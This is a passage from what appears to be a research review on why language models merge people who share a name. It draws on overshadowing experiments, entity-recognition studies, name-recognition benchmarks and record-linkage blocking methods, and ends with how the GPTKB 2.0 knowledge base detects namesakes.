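The training set contained 19.6 million tokens, and Zhang and colleagues varied one of three quantities at a time.

- **Relative popularity, P**, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- **Relative length, L**, is the combined length of the shared and distinguishing tokens, divided by the length of the distinguishing tokens alone. It ranged from 1 to 100.
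- **Model size, S**, is the number of parameters. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion.

The outcome is the relative hallucination rate, R. Its numerator is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, and its denominator is how often it gives the common answer to the common prompt, where that answer is right. Dividing by the second figure corrects for models that have not memorised even the common statements. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

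R(P) = α log(P/P₀), R(L) = β log(L/L₀), R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the values with a subscript zero are constants fitted to the results. Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted lines to predict the error rates of other models that they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0 percent of the actual rate.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reports relative hallucination rates for Llama-2-7B, in percent, at different imbalances.

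| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Where an event happened | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Random tokens | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

A model merges two people because facts about them compete, and rarity alone is not enough to cause this. A fact that appears fairly often in the training data can still lose to one that appears much more often and shares most of its wording. A model might therefore confuse a moderately well-known professor with a president of the same name, even if it would have recalled the professor correctly under a unique name.

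Overshadowing seems to be at least partly a matter of misdirected recall rather than merged storage. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the suppressed answers with a decoding method that doesn't change the model's weights, so the weights must still have held those answers.

### A famous and an obscure namesake

None of these experiments involved namesakes, but the law suggests what to expect. Suppose a singer and a petroleum engineer are both called Daniel Reed, and the singer appears in 100 times as many training texts as the engineer.

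The question "Where was Daniel Reed born?" contains nothing that points to the engineer. A model that has learned its training text well will nearly always give the singer's birthplace, which will be the right answer for most people who ask. The law describes cases where the question does contain a distinguishing word and the model fails to use it.

Suppose the question is "Where was the engineer Daniel Reed born?", and that half of the texts about the engineer call him an engineer, while only one in 10,000 texts about the singer call him one. The word is then 5,000 times as likely to appear if the question is about the engineer. Multiplied by prior odds of 1 to 100, this gives odds of 50 to 1, or a 98 percent probability, that the engineer is meant. At the same imbalance, Llama-2-7B gave the common answer to the rare question at a relative rate of 74 percent in the location task. Fame should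 count as prior odds, but the model gives the distinguishing word far too little weight against them.

The location figures also show how the error would grow with fame. A straight line on a logarithmic scale through the results at 10:1 and 100:1 rises about 7 percentage points with each doubling of the singer's lead. It predicts 60.4 percent at 25:1 and 67.4 percent at 50:1, close to the measured 59.4 and 67.8. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would pass 100 percent at about 1,300:1, and the gap between a celebrity and an engineer may well be larger than that.

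The wording of the question also affects L. If each word counts as one token, the question about "the engineer Daniel Reed" has seven tokens, one of which distinguishes him, so L is 7. "Where was the Aberdeen petroleum engineer Daniel Reed born?" has nine tokens, three of which distinguish him, so L falls to 3. Adding distinguishing details should therefore help, while adding text that fits both men should hurt. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the second effect in GPT-4o. Asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0 percent. When they described the box at greater length and mentioned only once that the cat was dead, it answered 50 percent.

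According to linkage theory, details that two people share should have almost no effect on the choice between them, but in an overshadowed model these details make the wrong answer more likely.

The effect of model size is the part of the law that is least safe to apply to current systems. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, but in the experiment with company names, the largest models chose the right reading most often. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same data. Large commercial models also train on far more text, which would include more about obscure people. The law describes one cause of conflation, and better training may outweigh it.

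### Whether mentions of different entities stay apart

If models routinely stored namesakes as one person, the internal vectors for the two namesakes should be indistinguishable. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues tested this for entities of all kinds in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), using about 160,000 sentences with already labelled mentions. They took the vector at the last token of each mention from five models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They entered each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy, so that words after the mention could also influence it.

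Then they checked whether the vectors formed one cluster per entity. Purity falls when an entity's cluster contains mentions of other entities, the equivalent of a false merge. Inverse purity falls when an entity's own mentions are spread across several clusters, as in a false split. An F1 score combines the two, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

For mentions that could refer to several entities, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 overall. The separation between entities comes from context and builds up through the layers. In Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the start to 0.87 by layer 8. Mentions of the country of Georgia and the US state were mixed together at first but clearly separate by layer 8.

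One entity can also go by several names, which invites false splits. Here the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, a range that can't be compared directly with the first because Sakata and colleagues grouped the data differently. The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5. These splits affected answers too. When Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B where an organisation was headquartered or when it was founded, using each of its names, the most frequent answer accounted for 71 percent of replies if the names were similar and 39 percent if they were not.

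These results suggest that merged storage isn't usual, but they don't rule it out for the people most at risk. Sakata and colleagues dropped every entity with fewer than five mentions in their data. They also point out that the measure can't detect a model confusing Barack Obama with Michelle Obama unless both are in the data.

The method also measures the best case for separation. Before clustering, it reduces each vector to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions in which the groups differ most. A high score therefore shows that the vector contains the information needed to separate two entities, but not that the model uses it.

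They tested that too, by inserting an entity's vector, such as the one for San Diego, into a prompt that asked Llama-2-13B whether it referred to San Diego or San Francisco. Accuracy over about 7,800 entities peaked at 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was only slightly higher for entities with better-separated vectors, with a correlation of 0.18. So a model can represent two entities differently and still answer as if they were the same.

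### Recognising a name

A model could avoid many false merges by declining to answer about people it doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues found a mechanism that does roughly this. They counted an entity as known if Gemma 2 got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector into a few directions that people can often interpret. One direction was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones, and this held for players, films, cities and songs.

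These directions influence whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Part of the reason is that the attention heads that extract attributes attend more to a known name than to an unknown one, and the "unknown" direction weakens that attention.

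Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a summary in the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many hallucinations occur when this suppression happens by mistake.

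A shared name seems likely to cause that mistake. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 72.8 percent. For the unknown Michael Batkin, its most likely completion was "golf", at 12.1 percent. An accountant called Michael Jordan would be as unknown as Batkin but have a famous name. If the recognition signal depends mainly on the name, the model will treat him as known and supply facts about the basketball player. This is an inference, because neither Anthropic's study, as summarised, nor Ferrando and colleagues' experiments included such a case.

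Tuomi's work suggests how conflation and invention might differ inside a model. He compared prompts about real inventors and scientists with matching prompts about made-up ones and converted the difference between their vectors into words. For Nikola Tesla, the words from Phi-2 included "alternating" and "electric". For the fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche, they were only fragments of his name, although the model confidently credited him with the first practical electric motor. In a conflated answer, facts about another real person would presumably appear among these words. Tuomi used hand-picked prompts and small models, and he warns that a fact can be present without showing up as a word.

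### The pull of a better-known person

A model can also confuse people with different surnames. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) gave a model a description of Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who had founded several companies. The model assigned a far higher probability to "Elon Musk" than to "Elon Ganor". When they translated its final layer into words, concepts related to Musk dominated. The two men share a first name and a line of work, and in the training text that combination nearly always refers to Musk.

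Bhatia and colleagues call this process drift because the wrong reading tends to take over gradually. They show it layer by layer in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using the word "bank" in a prompt about a river. At layer 15, the concepts closest to the model's state still concerned rivers and water. By layer 23, they were increasingly about money, and the answer was about finance. Because the model still represented the right meaning at layer 15, the error fits misdirected recall better than merged storage.

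They also scored how much of the model's final state matched the reading that the context called for. Lower scores went with higher error rates (a correlation of −0.863). This is limited evidence about causes, because the model computes its answer directly from the final state, so a final state full of financial words will almost inevitably produce a financial answer. The intermediate layers are better evidence of how the error develops, but for Ganor the published trace covers only the last layer of a single example.

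### Two facts under one name

Merged storage is difficult to study where it occurs naturally, but one experiment comes close to creating it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested what happens when training texts contradict each other about one person. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of them a second biography that differed only in the university or the employer. They trained models on these texts and, for comparison, trained another version of each model without the contradictory biographies.

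Pham and colleagues present this as conflicting information about one person. But the training texts would be the same if there were two men called Niels Cavalli who differed only in where they had studied, so the model could not learn from them whether there was one man or two.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the versions with and without contradictions behaved alike until about layer 40, both becoming steadily more certain of the next token. After that, the version without contradictions settled on one university, while the other became less certain as a second candidate gained probability. In the three other models, the conflict also appeared in the last few layers.

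The model still held both facts after training. For each person, Pham and colleagues identified the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the answer the model had not given, and amplified them. This switched the answer to the other university or employer in 84 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. For facts about real entities, the method worked in only 48 to 78 percent of cases, probably because real names appear in many other training texts that the researchers could not control.

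When storage is merged in this setting, the model keeps both universities and loses only the information about whose they were. The stronger signal then determines the answer. Pham and colleagues also looked for a common set of heads that settles such conflicts and found no good evidence of one, though their search was fairly coarse. If none exists, no part of the model is dedicated to detecting that one Niels Cavalli has two universities.

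### Where the comparison with record linkage breaks down

Record linkage and model memory share the problem of mentions without identifiers, and the match weights of linkage theory provide a standard for judging a model's answers. But the two differ in how errors happen and how to correct them.

Any merge in a model is a by-product of many small changes to its weights during training, with no explicit decision about whether two mentions refer to the same person. A developer therefore has no threshold to raise to make merges less likely, and no list of doubtful pairs to send to a clerk.

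A model also has no separate record for each person, because the facts about one person are spread over weights that also encode facts about many others. Researchers can sometimes find neurons or attention heads that matter for a particular name, but these don't form a record that anyone could inspect. In a register, both original entries still exist under their shared number after a false merge, and an auditor can compare them.

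Another difference is that a linkage program usually decides once whether to merge two records, and everyone who uses the register works with the result. With misdirected recall, the outcome depends on the prompt, so the same model can merge two people in one answer and separate them in the next. The term "false merge" therefore describes an answer when recall is misdirected, and describes the model itself only when the two people are merged in storage.

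Finally, a clerk who discovers a wrong link in a register can delete it, which restores the two people's separate records. A model with merged storage has no link to delete, and its developer can't simply subtract the training steps that caused the problem. The developer would have to find texts that distinguish the two people and train the model on those.

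## Which people are most at risk of being merged

A model can learn to keep two people apart only if its training text distinguishes them, and for most people there is little such text. This shortage does not always lead to a merge, because the model may instead decline to answer or make something up. The evidence is good on how the amount of text about a person affects how accurately models answer questions about them, but much weaker on how often models confuse that person with someone else.

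### How much a model has read about someone

Two 2023 studies, one by Kandpal and colleagues and one by Mallen and colleagues, showed that language models are much less reliable on obscure facts than on popular ones. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in a fact's popularity. Larger models were more accurate on obscure facts, and retrieved documents helped when models couldn't answer correctly without them.

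*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) built on this work by testing 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Among open models of known size, scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Release date made no detectable difference, so a 2026 model scored about as well as a 2023 model of the same size.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 percent of the questions correctly. On the hardest tier, which includes computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, the best models scored between 22 and 28 percent. Li counted refusals as misses, which lowers the scores of cautious models. Models can therefore answer questions about far more obscure people than they could in 2023, but they still fail on many. Tests that draw questions from public databases also leave out many of the most obscure people, because many entities in a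 model's memory have no Wikidata entry, as Hu and colleagues found.

A famous subject can also have facts that few texts mention. Li asked models for the names and founding years of universities, bridges, museums and similar things. For those with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right year only 47 percent of the time. Between 37 and 47 percent of answers about years were wrong, probably because almost any four-digit number looks plausible.

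If models are equally poor at birth years, they will often be wrong about the fact that best separates two namesakes. This is an inference, because Li's questions about years did not cover people.

### Common names

In 345 of the questions, Li gave the model a computer scientist's name and asked for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li also told the model to say so if it didn't know the person. A judge model then compared each answer with a record of the researcher's work.

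Across 140 models, recognition averaged 7 percent for researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59 percent for those with 10,000 or more, but citation measures explained only about 35 percent of the variation between researchers. Many highly cited researchers had very low recognition rates, while almost none with few citations had high ones.

The name itself seems to account for some of the remaining difference. Li compared researchers who had common East Asian names, in forms such as a two-character Chinese name or a surname with a single initial, with researchers whose names had a unique spelling. When Li controlled for citations, models recognised the common names 22.6 percent of the time and the unique names 44.6 percent. Li gives no margin of error with these figures and warns that the groups may differ in other ways.

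The problem may extend beyond East Asian names. Eric Mitchell led the work on DPO, a widely used method for training language models, but only 57 percent of models recognised him. Li suggests this is because web pages about a film director and other unrelated people dominate the results for Mitchell's name.

Failing to recognise someone is different from merging them with someone else, and the gap between the two kinds of name could have several causes.

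A model might conflate several people by storing them under one name, then answer about the wrong one. Li's judge would normally mark that answer wrong, but it would also mark an invented answer wrong, so we can't tell from the scores how often conflation happens.

How often a model declines to answer limits how often it can merge two people. In the three hardest tiers, wrong answers made up on average 11 percent of the failures of Anthropic's Claude models, and refusals made up the rest. For Google's smaller Gemma models, wrong answers made up 89 to 97 percent of failures. If a Claude model missed the common names at the average rate of 77.4 percent, and 11 percent of those misses were wrong answers, at most about 9 percent of its responses could be about the wrong person. The same calculation for a Gemma model gives a limit of about 70 percent, which is too high to be informative.

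Another possible cause is justified caution. If a model's training data covers five researchers called Liu Yang, it is reasonable for the model to answer that it doesn't know which one the question refers to, but Li's scoring counts that answer as ignorance.

Romanisation could also contribute. Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters, gives many different characters the same spelling, and English text usually omits the tone marks. Two people whose names differ in Chinese can therefore have the same name in English.

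Finally, English-language websites may contain less about these researchers. Citation counts are a poor guide to how many blog posts, tutorials and news articles mention a person.

In a later benchmark, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, adding a short description to each name. One test covered all 103 medallists of China's 2009 informatics olympiad, giving each name in Chinese characters and Latin letters, along with the year and the person's school. On average, only 10 percent of models recognised a gold medallist and 2 percent a bronze medallist. Romanisation can't explain these failures, so thin coverage is the likelier cause.

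Li and Shi also translated the question into Chinese for 240 entities. No group's average recognition changed by more than 4 percentage points, though a few little-known researchers with Chinese names gained up to 14 points. This is only indirect evidence about romanisation, because the experiment varied the language of the question rather than the spelling of the name.

Coverage also seems to matter among researchers with similar citation counts. Li and Shi found that models recognised computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley more often than equally cited peers at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. The questions described each person, so ambiguous names are unlikely to explain the difference.

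### Merged people in the test data

The gap might also come partly from errors in the test. Li had tried to remove researchers who shared a common name, then ran an automated check on the remaining 1,400 questions. The check flagged a researcher if OpenAlex, an open database of academic work, listed someone else with exactly the same name, a different institution and at least 100 citations.

The check flagged 89 questions: 59 about researchers who had a namesake, 29 in which a Wikidata label fitted several things of the same type, and one with a wrong reference answer. The 59 make up about one in six of the 345 questions about researchers. A model that answered correctly about the other namesake would normally have been marked wrong. Removing all 89 questions changed Li's estimates of individual leading models by less than 5 percent. However, the analysis of researchers covers all 345 questions,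 so its comparison of common and unique names probably still includes the ambiguous ones.

Li found a more serious problem when looking into why models barely recognised some highly cited researchers. Yan Jiao apparently had 46,000 citations but a recognition rate of 6 percent, and Xinming Wang had 45,000 and 1 percent. Their citations belonged to people with the same names in other fields, such as chemistry or medicine. (Li counts three such cases in the text but marks two in the table.) For another 16 names in the hardest tier, the OpenAlex profile belonged to a chemist, a virologist or someone else outside computer science, and Li found no computer scientist of that name. A model was right to decline those questions, and Li replaced them.

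These are false merges in a database, and they could exaggerate the difference between common and unique names. Merging namesakes inflates the citation counts of people with common names. Controlling for citations might then match someone who earned 5,000 citations with someone who earned 500 and was wrongly credited with 4,500 more. Models would probably know less about the second person whatever their name was. Li warns that highly cited profiles with common names need checking, but the effect on this comparison is an inference.

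Further tests could separate the five explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflation | Wrong answers fit a real namesake | Compare each wrong answer with the profiles of everyone who has that name |
| Justified caution | Models decline, but answer correctly once they know the person's university | Ask with and without the university, and count refusals separately |
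| Romanisation | Models do better when the name is in Chinese characters | Ask the same question with each spelling |
| Thin coverage | Models fail even when the question identifies the person precisely | Match researchers by how many web pages discuss them |
| Inflated citation counts | The gap shrinks once the counts are correct | Repeat the comparison with hand-checked lists of publications |

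Thin coverage and inflated citation counts are the risk factors with the most direct support so far. Models also have less information about people with common names, but this is weak evidence that they merge those people.

### Biographies of the wrong person

Li and Shi's score, NameRank, comes closer to measuring conflation. Each model receives a name and a short description, such as "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs". The description gives the person's role and field but never their specific work. The model must write about 150 words on that person, or reply "unknown" if it doesn't recognise them.

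A judge model counts the answer as recognition if it includes at least one specific, true fact about that person that nobody could guess or work out from the description. An accurate biography of a different Wei Zhang scores zero. NameRank is the share of the 36 models that pass, so a score of 0.12 means about four models passed. Invented people scored no more than 0.02, which shows that models rarely pass by guessing.

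Li and Shi counted 84,518 answers that showed recognition and 43,831 that did not, with refusals counted separately. The answers without recognition were about 26 percent of all replies, including refusals. Some were biographies of namesakes, but others were invented or only restated the description, so biographies of entirely the wrong person make up at most about a quarter of replies and probably far fewer.

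Li and Shi note that some of the most misleading answers were confident, fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names. Some of these may be conflations, because a biography that looks fabricated may be true of a namesake nobody has looked up. Li and Shi have released the models' answers, so other researchers could search them for facts about namesakes.

That search should include the successful answers too. A single true fact is enough to pass, so a biography that combines two people can count as recognition, and the Hanley biography would probably count for either man. NameRank is good at detecting descriptions of entirely the wrong person, but it can miss the partial merges that are hardest for readers to notice.

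### People known for a distinctive work

NameRank also shows that models often recognise a piece of work more reliably than its creator. Models recognised Tianshou, a software library for machine learning, at a rate of 0.78, but its creator, Jiayi Weng, at 0.22. Li and Shi examined ten such pairs, and in seven the work scored higher than its creator. The exceptions were Andrej Karpathy, Mira Murati and Demis Hassabis, who are well known for other reasons.

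The same pattern appears in larger groups.

| Group | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Originators of a named method | 0.65 |
| Authors of award-winning papers | 0.53 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Authors listed on the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

A distinctive work could help a model distinguish its creator from namesakes. In record linkage, an unusual project name has a very low u-probability, because two different people are unlikely to have created projects with the same name. If a text mentions both Weng and Tianshou, it is therefore fairly clear which Weng it refers to.

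Texts often mention the work without its creator, though. None of the models' answers about Tianshou named Weng, and only a quarter of their answers about Weng named Tianshou. Li and Shi also added the work's name to questions about eleven creators. On average, this made almost no difference to whether a model could give another fact about the person (a change of −0.01). Naming the work may still help a model choose between two people it already has information about, but Li and Shi did not test that.

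Li and Shi found that models mostly declined to describe people named in long contributor lists, who might seem easy to confuse because they are obscure and share an employer and a project. Some models almost never decline, and the risk of conflation is presumably higher with those.

### Namesakes of famous people

The most direct evidence concerns ordinary people who share a name with a celebrity. In the main experiment of *When the Text Is Silent*, three models read short texts about ordinary people and labelled each person's occupation, age bracket and country, using only the text. Some had exactly the same name as one of 995 public figures. Others shared only a first name or surname with the figure, had a name that differed by one letter, or had an unrelated name.

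When the text contradicted what the models knew about the public figure, none of them answered with the figure's details. This fits the linkage theory standard that one clear conflict should usually be enough to distinguish two people.

When the text didn't mention occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered that they couldn't determine them. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation in 17.0 percent of cases, the age bracket in 14.9 percent and the country in 6.8 percent. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer after reading only that she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. This is a reasonable guess, because most texts that mention a Sheryl Crow are about the singer, but the model would have given another woman with that name the singer's career.

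Lasting fame increased the effect. Luna filled in the occupation 30.7 percentage points more often for figures who attracted steady attention than for unrelated names, but only 7.3 points more often for people who had been in the news for a single month.

Similar names had little effect on the labels, though the models clearly detected the resemblance. In a separate test, each model was given a name without any text and asked whether it recognised the person. When the name was one letter away from a public figure's, Claude connected it to the figure 66.0 percent of the time, Luna 79.2 percent and Gemini 95.3 percent. These results do not show that the models merged anyone, because the prompt gave them a place to report a resemblance. Flagging a likely misspelling is useful, as long as the model allows that the spelling may be correct.

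In the labelling task, Luna supplied remembered facts in about 1 percent of cases when a name was one letter away, and the other two models never did. Sharing only a first name or surname had no effect in any model. The MacIsaac case shows that such errors do happen, though it involved web search as well as a model.

In the recognition test, the models also falsely reported recognising people. Gemini reported recognising a specific person for 19.9 percent of the unrelated names, Luna for 14.5 percent and Claude for 5.1 percent. Some of these reports may have been correct, because the list excluded the names of well-known people but not those of minor public figures.

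### Name frequency and reliance on memory

Models may rely more on memory when they have seen a name more often. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *MemoReason*, using 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones and asked questions about both versions. On reasoning questions where the correct answer changed with the details, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

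For one of the models, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Tighidet and colleagues could count how often the names in each passage occurred in the training text. If frequent names encourage reliance on memory, accuracy should have dropped more on passages with more frequent names. They found no clear relationship (correlation −0.103, 95 percent confidence interval −0.252 to 0.028).

This is consistent with the finding that models remember popular facts better, because the models in this experiment were given the relevant passage. The test also had little chance of detecting an effect, because all the subjects were famous and the researchers averaged the counts for each passage, so one very common name could dominate the result. The researchers do not rule out an influence of training exposure.

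When models failed a reasoning question about an invented version, they gave the original passage's answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of cases. *When the Text Is Silent* also found that models seldom replaced what a text stated with what they remembered.

The overshadowing experiments suggest that the risk of merging namesakes depends on how often one person appears relative to the other. A count of the name "Daniel Reed" is probably the wrong measure, because it adds the singer and the engineer together. To measure the ratio, someone would have to work out which Daniel Reed each text is about, which is itself a record linkage problem.

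### Risk conditions from highest to lowest

No study has compared all of these conditions on the same people, so the order is a judgment.

1. **Having the same name as someone who has been famous for years, when nothing else identifies the person.** Measured. One of three current models sometimes supplied the famous person's details in a labelling task, and the other two did not.
2. **Having the same name and field as a better-known person.** Inferred. Linkage theory and the overshadowing experiments both point this way.
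3. **Having a common name and no well-known, distinctive work.** Partly measured. Models recognise people with common names less often, but it is an inference that they also merge them more often.
4. **Being obscure, when the model rarely declines to answer.** Partly measured. Researchers have measured both poor recall of obscure people and large differences in how often models decline. Nobody has counted how many of the resulting errors come from a real namesake.
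5. **Appearing in the same context as someone with a different name.** Inferred. Cases such as Martin Bernklau's suggest that this happens, but there is no estimate of how often.
6. **Having a name one letter away from a famous person's.** Measured. This led to remembered facts in about 1 percent of cases in one model and never in the other two.
7. **Sharing only a first name or surname with a famous person.** Measured. It had no effect on the labels in any of the three models.

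## Choosing which people to compare

An auditor who looks for merged people in a model's memory must first choose which pairs of people to test. Testing every pair is impractical for a large group. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many people make about a hundred times as many pairs. GPTKB 2.0, the knowledge base that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-5.1, contains 1,592,185 entities and therefore about 1.27 trillion pairs. Building it took 47.7 million requests to OpenAI's models over 70 days. At that rate, one request per pair would take about 5,100 years.

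Linkage programs avoid the problem as Newcombe did, by comparing only pairs that share a key, such as a postcode or the sound of a surname. Statisticians call this blocking. If blocking drops a true match, the program never joins the two records, which is a false split. An auditor instead looks for pairs that the model might falsely merge, so any pair that blocking drops may be a conflation that the audit misses. The techniques should carry over to auditing model memory, but this is an inference from the linkage literature.

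### Keys, passes and similarity search

*Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (Murray, 2016) uses two tiny address files to show how much the choice of key affects which pairs are compared. The first file lists Jane Calder, Paul Frankes and Heather Porter, and the second lists Jane Kalder and Heather Porter, which makes six possible pairs. A program that requires the same first letter of the surname finds the two Heathers but separates Calder from Kalder. If it requires the same postcode instead, it finds the two Janes but misses the Heathers, because Heather's postcode is 15236 in one file and 51236 in the other. Keeping any pair that agrees on either key finds both likely matches and skips the other four pairs.

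*A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) defines two measures of this trade-off. Pair completeness is the share of true matches that blocking keeps. The reduction ratio is the share of possible pairs that it removes. In Murray's example, either key alone has a pair completeness of 50 percent and a reduction ratio of 83 percent. Together, the keys raise pair completeness to 100 percent but lower the reduction ratio to 67 percent.

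A common key for people is the surname with the first initial. *Collecting large-scale publication data at the level of individual researchers* (D'Angelo and van Eck, 2020) describes a system that uses this key to sort publications by author. "Grosso, Andrea Cesare", "Grosso, Andrea" and "Grosso, Anna" all go into the block "Grosso, A", and the system then scores pairs on evidence such as e-mail addresses and co-authors. Using the full first name would avoid comparing Andrea with Anna, but it would lose every paper that gives only an initial.

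Other methods tolerate spelling errors. One cuts each name into short overlapping fragments and compares records that share a fragment. With three-letter fragments, "Hanley" (han, anl, nle, ley) and "Handley" (han, and, ndl, dle, ley) share two. The sorted neighbourhood method sorts all keys alphabetically and compares each record only with those a few places away. It works well for errors at the end of a name, but an error in the first letter can move a record to a distant part of the list.

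Newer programs, such as *BlockingPy* (2025), turn each record into a vector and retrieve its approximate nearest neighbours. The search usually returns a fixed number, often five or twenty, so if 300 people share a name, it will leave out most of them.

### Pairs that blocking loses

If blocking drops a pair of records, no later step compares them, however strong the evidence that they match. They can sometimes still be linked through a third record that matches both, but not when the data consists of two files that each list every person only once. *Towards Universal Dense Blocking for Entity Resolution* (2024) cites this loss as a reason to put pair completeness first when choosing a blocking method, since the matching step can still remove surplus pairs.

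Error rates often leave out the true matches that blocking discards. Murray points out that the rates a Fellegi–Sunter program estimates after blocking apply only to the pairs that blocking kept. If blocking keeps 97 percent of true matches and the program links 98 percent of those, it finds about 95 percent of all true matches, but its own estimate will be close to 98 percent.

Measuring the loss directly would require a list of the true matches, which is what the linkage is supposed to produce. Dasylva and Goussanou (2022), in *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, had such a list and used it to check an estimate of the loss. Their data contained two accounts for each of 63,155 applicants to Canada's federal public service, and a unique identifier showed which accounts belonged together. They linked the accounts without the identifier. Blocking kept pairs with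 the same partial birth date and the same Soundex code for the given name or the surname. This reduced 3.99 billion pairs to 69,783 and kept 61,371 of the 63,155 true matches, so 2.8 percent were lost.

The estimate needs only the number of candidate partners that blocking leaves for each account. Without errors, every account would have exactly one. In fact the average was 1.105, and 1,659 accounts, or 2.63 percent, had none. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that blocking loses a share f of the right partners, and that wrong partners turn up at random, with an average of λ per account. Then:

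1 − f + λ = 1.105

f × e^(−λ) = 0.0263

The second equation holds because an account has no partner only if blocking lost the right one and kept no wrong ones. The solution is f = 0.030 and λ = 0.135, so the estimated loss is 3.0 percent. Dasylva and Goussanou's full model, which uses the whole distribution of partner counts, gives the same estimate.

This method assumes that each person appears exactly once in each file, which is not true of ordinary text. An older method, capture–recapture, uses two keys instead. If one key keeps *a* true matches, the other keeps *b*, and *c* are kept by both, the total number of true matches is about *ab/c*. Dasylva and colleagues consider it impractical, because the two keys must fail independently and someone must identify all the true matches that each key keeps. A badly garbled record tends to fail on both keys, so the method underestimates how many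 true matches are lost.

An average loss can also mislead. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (2024) shows how blocking can keep the matches of a majority group while losing those of a minority.

### How GPTKB 2.0 searches for namesakes

Hu and colleagues had to choose comparisons without a starting list of entities, because a model's memory doesn't provide one. They began with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-5.1 for facts about him. Each named person, place or thing in the answers became a new subject. For every mention, the program had to decide whether the knowledge base already contained that entity.

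In the finished knowledge base, 131,990 entities share 41,275 labels. Divided evenly among the labels, they would make about 145,000 same-label pairs. The real number is higher because some labels have far more entities than others. "Faculty of Law" has 309, which alone make 47,586 pairs, and "Terminal 1" has 113. Counting these two labels separately raises the minimum to about 201,000 pairs, roughly one in six million of all possible pairs.

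Comparing only identical labels would take little compute but miss aliases such as "MBTA" for the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority. The program therefore searches twice. Suppose GPT-5.1 outputs *Munich* as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric.

1. **Search by label.** The program retrieves the five existing entities whose labels are most similar to "Munich". GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, sees their descriptions together with the eliciting fact, which is the statement about Amalric. It can choose one of the five, answer "none of the above", or answer that it is unsure. Since a city cannot be an actor's notable work, it should reject the city of Munich.
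2. **Describe the new entity.** If the answer was "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description from the label and the eliciting fact, in this case of a 2005 historical thriller.
3. **Search by description.** The program now considers only entities with exactly the label "Munich" and retrieves the five with the most similar descriptions. GPT-5-mini compares them with the new description and either chooses one or confirms that the film is new.

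An "unsure" answer is like a possible link in record linkage, but no clerk reviews it, and the fact is not linked to any entity. Once the film is in the knowledge base, later requests for facts include its description along with its name.

The second search is for labels like "Faculty of Law", where the first can show only five of 309 candidates. By the time the program had explored 500,000 entities, the first search had produced 5.7 million merges and the second 105,000. The second search found an existing entity for about 7 percent of the mentions that the first had classed as new.

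Both searches depend on how much information the eliciting fact contains. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), a follow-up that lets users build such knowledge bases from other models, reports that one fact is often not enough to tell which namesake it refers to. It also warns that a wrong description misdirects the second search, so its version supplies the knowledge base's topic as extra context.

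The instructions for writing descriptions may add to this risk because they tell GPT-5.1 to use what is most defining and well known about the entity. If an obscure person has a famous namesake, the model could describe the famous one instead, and the second search would then merge the two. This is an inference, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

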